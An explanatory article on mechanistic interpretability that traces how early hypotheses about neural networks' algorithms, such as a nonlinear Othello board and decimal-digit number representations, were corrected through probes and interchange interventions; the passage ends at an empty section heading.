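# Why first hypotheses about neural networks' algorithms were wrong, and what corrected them

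## What does it mean to be wrong about a network's algorithm?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks compute their answers. A neural network turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions, using thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the network's shape, the data and the training objective, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the method the network ends up using, and the objective reveals little about it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that knowing a language model learned to predict the next piece of text tells an observer very little about how it does so.

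Researchers propose an algorithm for a network and test it against the network's internals. Their first hypothesis is the earliest account of the algorithm that they published or say they held. In several documented cases, the first hypothesis was wrong, sometimes after it had passed careful tests.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of these cases concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, fragments of words, single numbers) and keeps a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform information within one position. The residual stream after any layer is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs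 of all components so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this additive structure among the main reasons why transformers are suited to being analyzed part by part. At the end, the network converts the last vector into logits, one score for each possible output, and turns the scores into probabilities. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

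A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the network should predict C. In a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, one head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. A second head, at the final B, attends to that position and raises the logit of C.

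### Reading, removing and swapping

Suppose a network takes three numbers a, b and c and outputs their sum, and one internal site, such as the residual stream at one position after one layer, is clearly related to the answer. According to account S, the site holds a+b, and later layers add c. According to account T, it holds b+c, and later layers add a. S and T are rival accounts, meaning two proposed algorithms for the same behaviour of the same network. The quantity a+b is a high-level variable, meaning a quantity in a proposed algorithm that is supposed to correspond to something inside the network.

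The easiest test to run is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a variable from activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe can compute more. If a linear probe reads a+b from the site almost perfectly, the result is consistent with S, but also with a site that only stores a and b separately, because the probe can add them. If the site also stores c, another probe will read b+c just as well. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no part in producing the output. A successful probe shows that information is available at the site, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses.

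In ablation, researchers overwrite a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, and check what the network can no longer do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that averages are gentler, because zeros can push a network into states that never occur in normal operation. If ablating the site ruins the sums, the site matters, but S and T both predict this, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. If ablating a component changes little, the component may still matter, because another may do the same job. Removing both would then change a great deal.

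S and T predict different outputs under an interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input, (1,2,4), whose correct answer is 7. We then run it on a source input, (5,3,6), and save the activations at the site. Then we rerun the base input, replacing its activations at the site with the saved ones. If S is right, the site now carries 5+3 = 8, the later layers add the base's 4, and the answer should be 12. If T is right, the site carries 3+6 = 9, the later layers add the base's 1, and the answer should be 10.

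| What the site holds | Answer after a swap from (5,3,6) | Answer after a swap from (5,3,8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the answer depends on | 7 | 7 |
| a+b (account S) | 12 | 12 |
| b+c (account T) | 10 | 12 |
| a+c | 13 | 15 |
| a+b+c | 14 | 16 |

The source (5,3,8) can't distinguish S from T, since both predict 12. With primes marking the source, S predicts a′+b′+c and T predicts a+b′+c′, so they agree whenever a′−a = c′−c. Here both differences are 4. A researcher who tried only such pairs would see S pass every time, but T would pass the same tests. With numbers drawn at random from 1 to 10, about 7% of pairs are of this kind, so a large random sample would quickly expose a false account, but a few tidy examples might not.

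Geiger and colleagues proposed testing an adding network this way. Their example uses the base (1,2,3) and the source (4,5,6), and predicts an output of 12 (4+5+3) if the site holds a+b. But the output would also be 12 if the site held b+c or a+c, because every source number exceeds its base number by 3. Their argument still holds because they require the match for every pair of inputs, but this example alone could not distinguish the three hypotheses.

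### When an algorithm and a network line up

Causal abstraction is the claim that the variables of a high-level algorithm correspond to parts of a network, so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theory paper, breaks the step from network to algorithm into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The resulting algorithm is far simpler than the network, but it can still predict the effects of interventions exactly.

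An algorithm seldom fits a network exactly, so researchers report the share of interchange interventions in which the two give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the convention that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network at 100% and approximately abstracts it below that, with the score indicating the degree.

A score below 100% is harder to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested the adding example on GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model from OpenAI, which they trained further until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. At every layer they tested seven accounts of what the site holds: one of the three numbers, one of the three pairwise sums, or the total. For each account they searched the residual stream for the 256 directions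 that, when swapped, best reproduced the account's predictions.

Each of the numbers a, b and c could be located up to layer 4, which suggests that no adding had happened yet. At layer 11 only the total was left. In the layers between, a+b scored higher than b+c or a+c, though none of the three scored perfectly. The higher score for a+b fits the architecture, since each position in this kind of transformer can draw on earlier positions but not later ones.

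The total scored perfectly at every layer because swapping everything that bears on the answer produces the source input's answer, whatever the algorithm. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model. They interpret the middle layers as a mixture, in which different inputs are at different stages of the addition. The scores are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it. They also ask whether an account is mostly right or thoroughly misleading if 70% of swaps succeed.

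All these tests try to assess faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed explanation matches what the network computes. Kadem and Zheng distinguish it from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks to people, and an explanation can have either one without the other. Nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because that would require already knowing the mechanism, so researchers use indirect measures. Pîslar and colleagues use the interchange score. For circuits, the usual checks are necessity (the behaviour fails without the circuit) and sufficiency (the behaviour survives with only the circuit running). Barez and colleagues add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

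### Where the first guess comes from

Hypotheses about a network's algorithm usually come from how people would do the task. Geiger and colleagues, for example, hypothesise that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, because a person might do it that way. They took a similar approach in their full-scale test, where they trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "not every". A tree-shaped logical procedure had generated the correct labels, and they hypothesised that BERT had learned something like that tree. BERT got 88% of the hardest test set right, and interchange interventions showed that it partly realised the tree's structure.

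The fact that the procedure defining a task works makes it an obvious candidate, but is only weak evidence that the network uses it. Pîslar and colleagues remark that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, if only because anyone can add useless steps to one that works. There may also be several sensible algorithms. For a second task, evaluating small logical expressions, they thought of two. One works outwards from the innermost brackets. The other first pushes the outer "not" inwards by De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (P and Q)" into "not P or not Q".

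The words people use for a task also shape the guess before anyone proposes an algorithm. People describe numbers by their decimal digits and a game board by the colours of its pieces, so researchers look for variables that represent digits and colours.

Researchers also take candidate algorithms from earlier papers. Geiger and colleagues recommend adapting them from linguistics and cognitive science, and researchers expect an algorithm found in one network to appear in the next. Barez and colleagues see decent support for the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar algorithms, but less for the idea that they store information in the same form. A borrowed hypothesis may therefore have the right steps but be wrong about what the activations contain.

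Hypotheses also came from patterns that researchers noticed in the network itself. Attention patterns were especially tempting because they can be displayed as maps of which words a head uses, and early studies found heads that linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to the nouns they stood for. Kadem and Zheng recount that some researchers later replaced the learned attention patterns with very different ones and got the same predictions, while others removed heads one by one and found that those with the highest attention weights were not always the ones that mattered. The early studies had found real patterns but had not run the causal tests needed to show that these patterns explained the network's behavior.

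### Three things that "wrong" can mean

An account of a network's algorithm can be false. For example, if the swap from (5,3,6) gives 10, the site does not hold a+b, so S is false as a description of that site on that input.

A hypothesis can also be true but incomplete. Perhaps the site holds a+b when the numbers are small and something else when they are large, or a second site does part of the computation. In the logic task of Pîslar and colleagues, each single account held perfectly on at most about half of the 64 possible inputs. Combined accounts, which applied two of these to different inputs, covered 75% in one case and 88% in another. Barez and colleagues cite networks trained on group operations, such as composing permutations, where later researchers twice judged the published explanation incomplete.

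The third possibility is that the account is true at another level of description. Suppose the site does hold a+b, but stores it as an angle on a circle. S is still correct about which quantity the site carries and how the output depends on it. S doesn't specify how the network represents that quantity or does the adding, so S isn't wrong just because the network uses angles.

This last defence is easy to abuse. An author whose account fails can always retreat to a vaguer version of it. The vaguest is the trivial model, in which the site simply holds whatever determines the answer, and no swap can refute that. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and strength, the share of inputs for which an account specifies some internal structure. A reasonable rule is that an account counts as true at a higher level only if it yielded predictions about interventions at that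 level and they held. The choice of level still depends partly on what the researcher wants to know, as Barez and colleagues concede, and some disputes over who was right are disagreements about that choice.

### Why first hypotheses fail, and how far the record can be trusted

Three causes of error recur in the documented cases. Researchers choose variables in human terms, as when they looked for black and white pieces inside a network that plays the board game Othello. They assume one exact algorithm where the network combines many simple local rules, each often but not always right. Beckmann and Queloz give reasons to expect this in language models, where sophisticated mechanisms run alongside shallow heuristics instead of replacing them. Finally, researchers rely on tests that rival accounts would also have passed, like the swap from (5,3,8). These causes reinforce one another, since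 a badly chosen variable lasts longest when no test could have distinguished it from a better one. Theorists have also shown that some of the ambiguity is inherent in interventions and would remain however many a researcher ran.

None of this shows how often first hypotheses fail. A paper that overturns a well-known account is more exciting to publish than one that confirms it, so failure looks more common than it is. But researchers also drop some guesses after an afternoon's work and never record them, which makes failure look rarer. There is no way to tell which effect is larger. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology that gives a sense of how strong this kind of selection can be. Positive results appeared in 96% of 152 standard papers, but in only 44% of 71 registered reports, which are guaranteed publication whatever the outcome. Barez and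 colleagues complain that interpretability papers, too, often present selected examples and leave out failures.

The networks are also mostly small. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and many cases involve networks that learned a single arithmetic task. Researchers can check accounts of small networks more thoroughly, so they are more likely to find the mistakes. Accounts of larger models may be wrong as often or more often, with fewer people able to notice.

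Few researchers wrote down their first hypothesis before analyzing the network. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI venues do not require preregistration, the public recording of predictions before an experiment, and argues that they should. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a test designed to show its central claim false, though three partially checked how sensitive the result was to its assumptions. The ten papers were hand-picked and coded by one person, so they illustrate the habit but don't show how common it is. One exception is *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, which set numerical pass marks before the analysis and credits the resulting clear failures with three of its most useful findings. If a first hypothesis was published before it was corrected, readers can check what it claimed, but if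 it appears only in the paper that corrects it, the authors are recalling their guess after seeing the answer.

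## Why did an Othello network's board look nonlinear?

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, they concluded that it represents the board nonlinearly. They released the network, so other researchers could check that conclusion. In 2023 two groups found that such a network represents the board linearly, but in terms of a different variable.

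In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre, and Black goes first. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A list of the moves therefore shows directly which squares hold discs, but not their current colours, because a disc can change colour many times and a move can flip discs several squares away.

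The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its input is only a list of squares such as "D3, E3", with no board, colours or rules. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction on new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorization, they trained a second copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been just repeating games from its training data.

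### Probes for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues then asked whether the board could be read from the activations. For each of the 64 squares, they trained probes to classify the square as black, white or empty from the residual stream after each layer.

Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer. The nonlinear probes had one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their error rate was 11.3% after the first layer and 1.7% after the seventh.

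A nonlinear probe might work out the board by itself, so Li and colleagues ran the same probes on an untrained copy of the network. There the nonlinear probes made errors on about 26% of squares, hardly better than the linear ones. This control rules out a probe that reconstructs the whole board from raw traces of the moves, but not one that does a last step of computation on quantities the trained network has already computed. The researchers concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

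### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited the activations. For example, to try to make the network continue as if a white disc on E6 were black, they calculated how each of the 512 numbers in the residual stream affects the nonlinear probe's output for E6. They shifted all the numbers slightly in the direction that makes "black" more likely, and repeated this until the probe classified the disc as black. This is gradient descent, the method that trains networks, applied to the activations instead of the weights. Later layers fetch information from earlier positions and can restore the old disc, so the researchers edited the last position at the fourth layer and again at every layer after it.

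If the network uses the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. If N moves were legal there, Li and colleagues took the network's N highest-scoring moves and counted the legal moves it missed plus the illegal ones it included. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, compared with 2.68 without the edit. It averaged 0.06 over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The second result is particularly strong evidence because the network could not have seen such boards in training.

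### A neuron that changed its meaning every move

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda was suspicious of gradient descent against a nonlinear probe because it is such a powerful technique. He expected that researchers who really understood a network's internals could edit them much more simply. He also expected linear representations in general, because every component of a transformer reads the residual stream through weighted sums, so later layers can easily use a feature stored as a direction. On this view, the probes were finding something simpler than the board and computing the board from it. But he counted the successful edits as moderate evidence against this view.

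Before training more probes, he looked for individual neurons he could interpret. Some fired on every other move. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, was active on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. The colours it responded to swapped every turn. But black normally plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 one of the mover's own.

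Further analysis suggested a third condition, that C0 was empty (the post numbers columns from 0). These three squares lie on a diagonal, and placing a disc on C0 traps the one on D1. The neuron therefore seems to detect that C0 is a legal move. However, it also slightly raised the score of D1, which doesn't fit because D1 is already occupied.

Nanda then trained one linear probe only on positions with black to move and another only on positions with white to move. Both were almost perfectly accurate, and one was almost exactly the negative of the other. To edit a square, he took the residual stream after layer 4, found its component along the probe's direction for that square, and reversed that component's sign. On his first try, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board. He calls the editing the weakest part of the work because he tried only a few cases and had to tune some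 by hand. He had also left out the first and last few moves of each game, which made his task somewhat easier than that of Li and colleagues.

### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, turned this into a systematic comparison. They used the same weights as Li and colleagues but changed the labels. Each square was now labelled "mine" if it held a disc of the player about to move, "yours" if it held an opponent's disc, and "empty" otherwise. The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe classified correctly. As a baseline, always guessing the most likely colour for that square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

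| Point in the residual stream | Linear probe: black, white, empty | Nonlinear probe: black, white, empty | Linear probe: mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The last column is probably shifted by one layer relative to the others. Point 0 should be the start of the residual stream, before any attention head has added information about earlier moves. According to the same paper, a probe at that stage can tell empty squares from filled ones only 76.8% of the time, so another probe can't be getting 90.9% on the harder three-way question. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and got 90.8%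 after the first layer, which fits a shift of one. The conclusion holds whether or not the column is shifted, because their linear probes for black and white stayed at 75–76% in every layer while those for mine and yours rose to 99.5%.

The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square, multiplied by a scaling factor, to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors over 1,000 test cases, about the same as the gradient method's 0.12. When they erased a disc, the simpler method left 0.02 errors and the gradient method left 0.11.

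A direction that meant "black" would have produced the wrong board whenever it was white's turn, so the low error count is evidence that the network encodes ownership, meaning whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that it does so linearly. The attention heads are further evidence of ownership. Both 2023 papers found heads that attend only to every second move, so some collect the moves of the player about to move and others collect the opponent's.

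The task also depends on ownership rather than colour. If someone swaps the colour of every disc and gives the turn to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so a network that only has to predict legal moves never needs to know which discs are black. People describe an Othello board by its colours because they see it from outside and each player usually keeps the same colour all game, whereas Othello-GPT has to predict moves for both players in turn.

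### Why a weighted sum can't recover the colour

The failure of the first linear probes follows from a short piece of algebra. Take a square that holds a disc, and let

- c = +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white,
- t = +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is,
- m = +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

Then c = m × t, as the four possible cases confirm.

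| About to move (t) | Disc belongs to (m) | Colour (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, +1 | Mover, +1 | Black, +1 |
| Black, +1 | Opponent, −1 | White, −1 |
| White, −1 | Mover, +1 | White, −1 |
| White, −1 | Opponent, −1 | Black, +1 |

Suppose the activations hold m and t, and a linear probe calculates w×m + v×t + b, with a positive result meaning black and a negative result meaning white. In the two black cases (m = t = 1 and m = t = −1), the results are w+v+b and −w−v+b. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2b, must be positive. In the two white cases, where m and t have opposite signs, the results are −w+v+b and w−v+b. Both must be negative, so their sum, which is also 2b, must be negative. 2b can't be both positive and negative, so no linear probe can get the colour from m and t in all four cases. This is the exclusive-or problem, a standard example of something linear classifiers can't do.

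The algebra also explains the two probes that Nanda trained separately. With black to move, t is always +1, so c = m, which is linear. With white to move, c = −m, so the second probe must be the negative of the first. Training a single probe on all positions mixes these opposite relationships, and they cancel out.

A few ReLU units are enough to solve the problem, because

mt = (|m+t| − |m−t|) / 2.

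If m and t are equal, the first absolute value is 2 and the second is 0, so the result is +1. If they differ, the values are 0 and 2, and the result is −1. If the square is empty and we set m to 0, the two terms cancel to give 0, which represents neither colour. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), four ReLU units followed by a weighted sum can do the calculation.

The nonlinear probes could therefore have read m and t from the activations and multiplied them. Nanda guessed that they had learned to do this. The algebra shows that it was possible, but not that the trained probes worked this way. The guess does fit the untrained control, since an untrained network would not have computed m, and a probe that could only multiply m and t would have lacked one of its inputs.

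### Where the 75% came from

A linear probe that can't recover the colour can still score 75%, mostly by recognizing empty squares. Averaged over a game, a little under half of the squares are empty, and they are easy to identify linearly because a square stays filled once somebody has played there. Nanda and colleagues could separate empty from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads. A probe that recognizes every empty square and guesses the colour of the others at random would be right about 73% of the time. Even on the *untrained* network, the linear probes of Li and colleagues scored about the same, 71–73%.

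Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, worked out more carefully what such a score can mean. Garg compares a probe with a floor, which is how well simple facts about the input already predict the answer, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. For Othello the ceiling is 100%, since the moves determine the board. The best floor came from a summary that records, for each square, whether and how long ago someone played there, and which player it was. This gives the board as it would look if nobody ever flipped a disc. The useful quantity is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe closes:

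(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The summary alone predicted black, white or empty correctly 80% of the time with the strongest of several decoders, and 76% with a linear decoder. Garg's linear probe on the activations was correct 74.5% of the time. When Garg gave a linear probe both the summary and the activations, it got 76.7%, against 76.8% with the summary alone, so the activations added nothing that a linear probe could use to determine the colours.

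For the labels "mine" and "yours", adding the activations raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9%. A linear probe on the activations alone scored 98.6% and closed 92% of the gap above the strongest baseline. That gap is due entirely to flips, so the activations must represent the results of the flips linearly.

The conclusion depends on which floor is used. If Garg had used only the move number and the position of the square, the floor would have been 62%, and the linear probe for black and white would have seemed to close a third of the gap. A richer summary that approximated the flips would raise the floor further. Garg also trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies used, so the probe scores are probably a little low. This matters most for the nonlinear probe for black and white, which scored 89% here but over 98% in the earlier work.

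### What Li and colleagues had right

Their main claim was that a network trained only to continue lists of moves builds a representation of the board and uses it to choose moves, and that claim still holds. Nanda and colleagues say their results don't contradict the earlier ones. Replacing the complicated edits with simple vector additions also made the evidence easier to trust.

The network has no simple linear representation of black and white discs, as first claimed. The mistake was to treat this as a claim about the board itself, because the same board is represented linearly when each disc is described as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. The successful edits could not have revealed this. Within any single position the turn is fixed, so changing a disc from white to black also changes whose disc it is, and both descriptions predict the same new legal moves.

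The claim that the network uses the board also needs limits. Hazineh and colleagues edited the board information in one layer at a time and compared the resulting scores for all moves with those the network gives when the edited board is the real one. The edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, though the probes were near their most accurate there, probably because the board information is still present after earlier layers have used it.

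They also found that a network with a single layer has a linear board representation but doesn't use it. The evidence that it doesn't use it is weak because, if the edit comes after the only layer, only the final conversion to logits remains to process the edited board. The edit would then probably fail whatever the network was doing. Their four-layer network, with one attention head per layer, behaved much like the eight-layer one. These comparisons averaged only 50 games and measured how similar the scores were, which is a looser test than counting illegal moves.

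The network may rely less on the board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were right with the earliest at which all the predicted moves were right. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end of the game. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares remain empty. But edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and something else there.

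### The same result in chess

Othello-GPT learned from random games, and the findings might not carry over to networks that learn from human play. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried the same techniques on a version trained on human Othello games. Karvonen suspected that 132,921 human games were too few, and trained language models on 16 million human chess games instead. The models received each game as a string of characters and learned to predict the next character.

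A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possible states. Linear probes identified the state correctly 99.6% of the time in a 16-layer model and 99.1% in an 8-layer model, compared with about 75% in untrained models. To test whether the models use the board, Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. If the model now treated the square as empty, its next moves should be legal on a board without the piece. In the 16-layer model, 92% were, compared with 40.5% when he left the activations alone. The edit also blurred the model's representation of other pawns, so its effect wasn't limited to the chosen piece. As in Othello, editing one layer at a time worked best in the middle of the network. In the 8-layer model, it succeeded up to 85.5% of the time in the middle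 layers and 42.5% at the last layer.

This is good evidence that a network can hold a linear, usable board representation in a harder game and after learning from human play. It is weaker evidence that the network represents pieces as mine or yours rather than as white or black. Karvonen adopted the mine/yours labels from Nanda and colleagues and trained one set of probes on white's moves and another on black's. Within each set the turn never changes, so "white" and "mine" are either the same label or exact opposites, and a network that stored absolute colours would have produced the same high scores. A single black/white probe across all moves would have distinguished the two accounts, but Karvonen doesn't report one.

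### Are 192 directions the right description?

The linear account describes the board as 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. It does not describe what the directions for "mine on D3" and "mine on E6" have in common. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for this shared structure in Othello-GPT.

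Their probe learns one vector for each square, one for each of the three states, and a map from the activations to a matrix that records which state goes with which square. It scores whether square s is in state f by multiplying the matrix by the vector for s on one side and the vector for f on the other. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, it reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. The square vectors also formed a pattern that followed the rows and columns of the board, though nothing in the training specified which squares are neighbours.

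The board's representation is still linear under this account. After training, the vectors for squares and states are fixed, so the score for any combination is still a weighted sum of the activations, and the new probe can't read anything that an ordinary linear probe couldn't. It adds a claim about how the 192 directions relate to one another. Lee and colleagues reconstructed the independently trained linear probes almost exactly from the parameters of a full-size version of their probe, which suggests that the separate directions are consequences of a more compact structure.

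Their edits don't favour the shared structure over the old linear directions. Changing the board through the new probe left almost no errors, even with several squares changed at once, but so did changing it through the linear directions. The case for the shared structure therefore rests on its compactness and on how closely its pieces match the linear probes.

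## Do language models represent numbers as decimal digits?

As with the Othello board, researchers first guessed that models represent numbers using the same variables people use. A model might store a number as a magnitude, a single quantity that grows with the number, or it might store the decimal digits and add them column by column, carrying a one whenever a column's sum exceeds nine.

Researchers have considered both whole-value and digit-based representations. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that Maltoni and Ferrara had suggested that language models may do arithmetic in "value space". It also describes linear probes by Zhu and colleagues, whose estimates correlated strongly with the true number but had low exact accuracy. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) proposed an algorithm with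 digits and carries for a small transformer. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) started from the carrying method because people usually add that way, and looked for its parts in small networks.

### Why a magnitude doesn't explain the sums

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model added magnitudes with a little noise, its typical errors would be small, such as 831 or 834 when the correct answer is 833. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit. They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it compared noisy magnitudes, 121 and 122 would be far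 harder to tell apart than 121 and 221.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested whether a linear representation of numbers could account for addition in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 contain an almost perfectly straight line. They used this line to add pairs of numbers by summing their positions and choosing the number nearest to the total. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. They call the test preliminary, and it covers only one way of fitting the line. But the result would explain why the probes of Zhu and colleagues gave good estimates and poor exact answers, since activations can represent a number's magnitude too imprecisely for addition.

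### The number 47 as four angles

A Fourier feature represents a number n by the cosine and sine of the angle 360° × n/T, where T is the period. Adding T to n adds a full turn to the angle, so n and n+T have the same cosine and sine. The table shows the angles for 47 at the four periods Kantamneni and Tegmark settled on, leaving out full turns.

| Period | Angle of 47 | Cosine, sine | What the angle tells about the number | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
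|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | −1, 0 | It is odd | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | −0.81, 0.59 | It leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | 72° |
| 10 | 252° | −0.31, −0.95 | It ends in 7 | 36° |
| 100 | 169.2° | −0.98, 0.19 | It ends in 47 | 3.6° |

In principle, the angle at period 100 identifies any number below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 47 into 46 or 48. At period 10, neighbours are 36° apart and easy to separate, but 47 has the same angle as 7 or 97. A network that combines the two can use the long period for the approximate size and the short one to choose among nearby numbers. Periods 2 and 5 provide a check on the last digit, because an odd number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7.

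The angle at period 10 encodes the last digit, since every number ending in 7 sits at 252° and no other number does. But it isn't a digit symbol, because ten symbols would be separate labels with no order, whereas on the circle 7 lies between 6 and 8, and 9 lies next to 0. Angles can also be added. For 47 + 38, the angles at period 10 are 252° and 288°. Their sum is 540°, which is 180° after a full turn, the position of 5, the last digit of 85. At period 100 the angles are 169.2° and 136.8°, which add up to 306°, the position of 85. Column addition needs a separate step to carry the one from 7 + 8, but adding angles does not. Researchers call this method the Clock algorithm.

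### Removing the slow waves or the fast ones

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. Each sum fits in a single token. The model got 99.74% of the held-out sums right.

To see how a model formed its answers to addition questions, researchers converted the residual stream after each layer into logits, as if that layer were the last. Between layers 20 and 30, the top answer was seldom right but often within 10 of the correct one. They also converted each component's output separately. For the question "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, while the attention layers mostly raised the logits of numbers at regular intervals. A Fourier transform writes such a pattern over the possible answers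 as a sum of waves. Across the test set, the strongest short-period waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

To test whether the waves had a causal role, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow waves (periods longer than about 10) or the fast ones from the layers' contribution to the logits. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

| Layers filtered | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
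|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

When the slow waves were filtered out of the MLP layers, the model's wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. When the fast waves were filtered out of the attention layers, the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly work out its remainders. These roles overlap, because filtering the fast waves out of both did far more damage than filtering them out of the attention layers alone. The filters also act on how the layers score possible answers, so the results show more about how the model produces 108 than about how it represents 15 and 93.

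Zhou and colleagues then trained the same architecture on the same task from random weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy, making about twenty times as many errors as the pre-trained model, and showed none of the fast waves. Its wrong answers were typically off by one. The smaller GPT-2 small reached 53.95% from random weights. When it was given the pre-trained model's number embeddings (the vectors that start the residual stream) and these were kept fixed, it reached 100% with all five random seeds. Pre-trained embeddings have strong components at the same short periods, so they concluded that pre-training on text supplies the Fourier features.

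"Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition" reports similar waves in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which were prompted with examples and not trained further. For three closed models, only the errors could be studied. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, as were 87% of those of Google's PaLM-2. This counts against the idea that the models represent a number as a magnitude. It isn't evidence for angles in particular, because a model that adds digit by digit and gets one column wrong could also miss by a multiple of 10.

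### A circle for each digit

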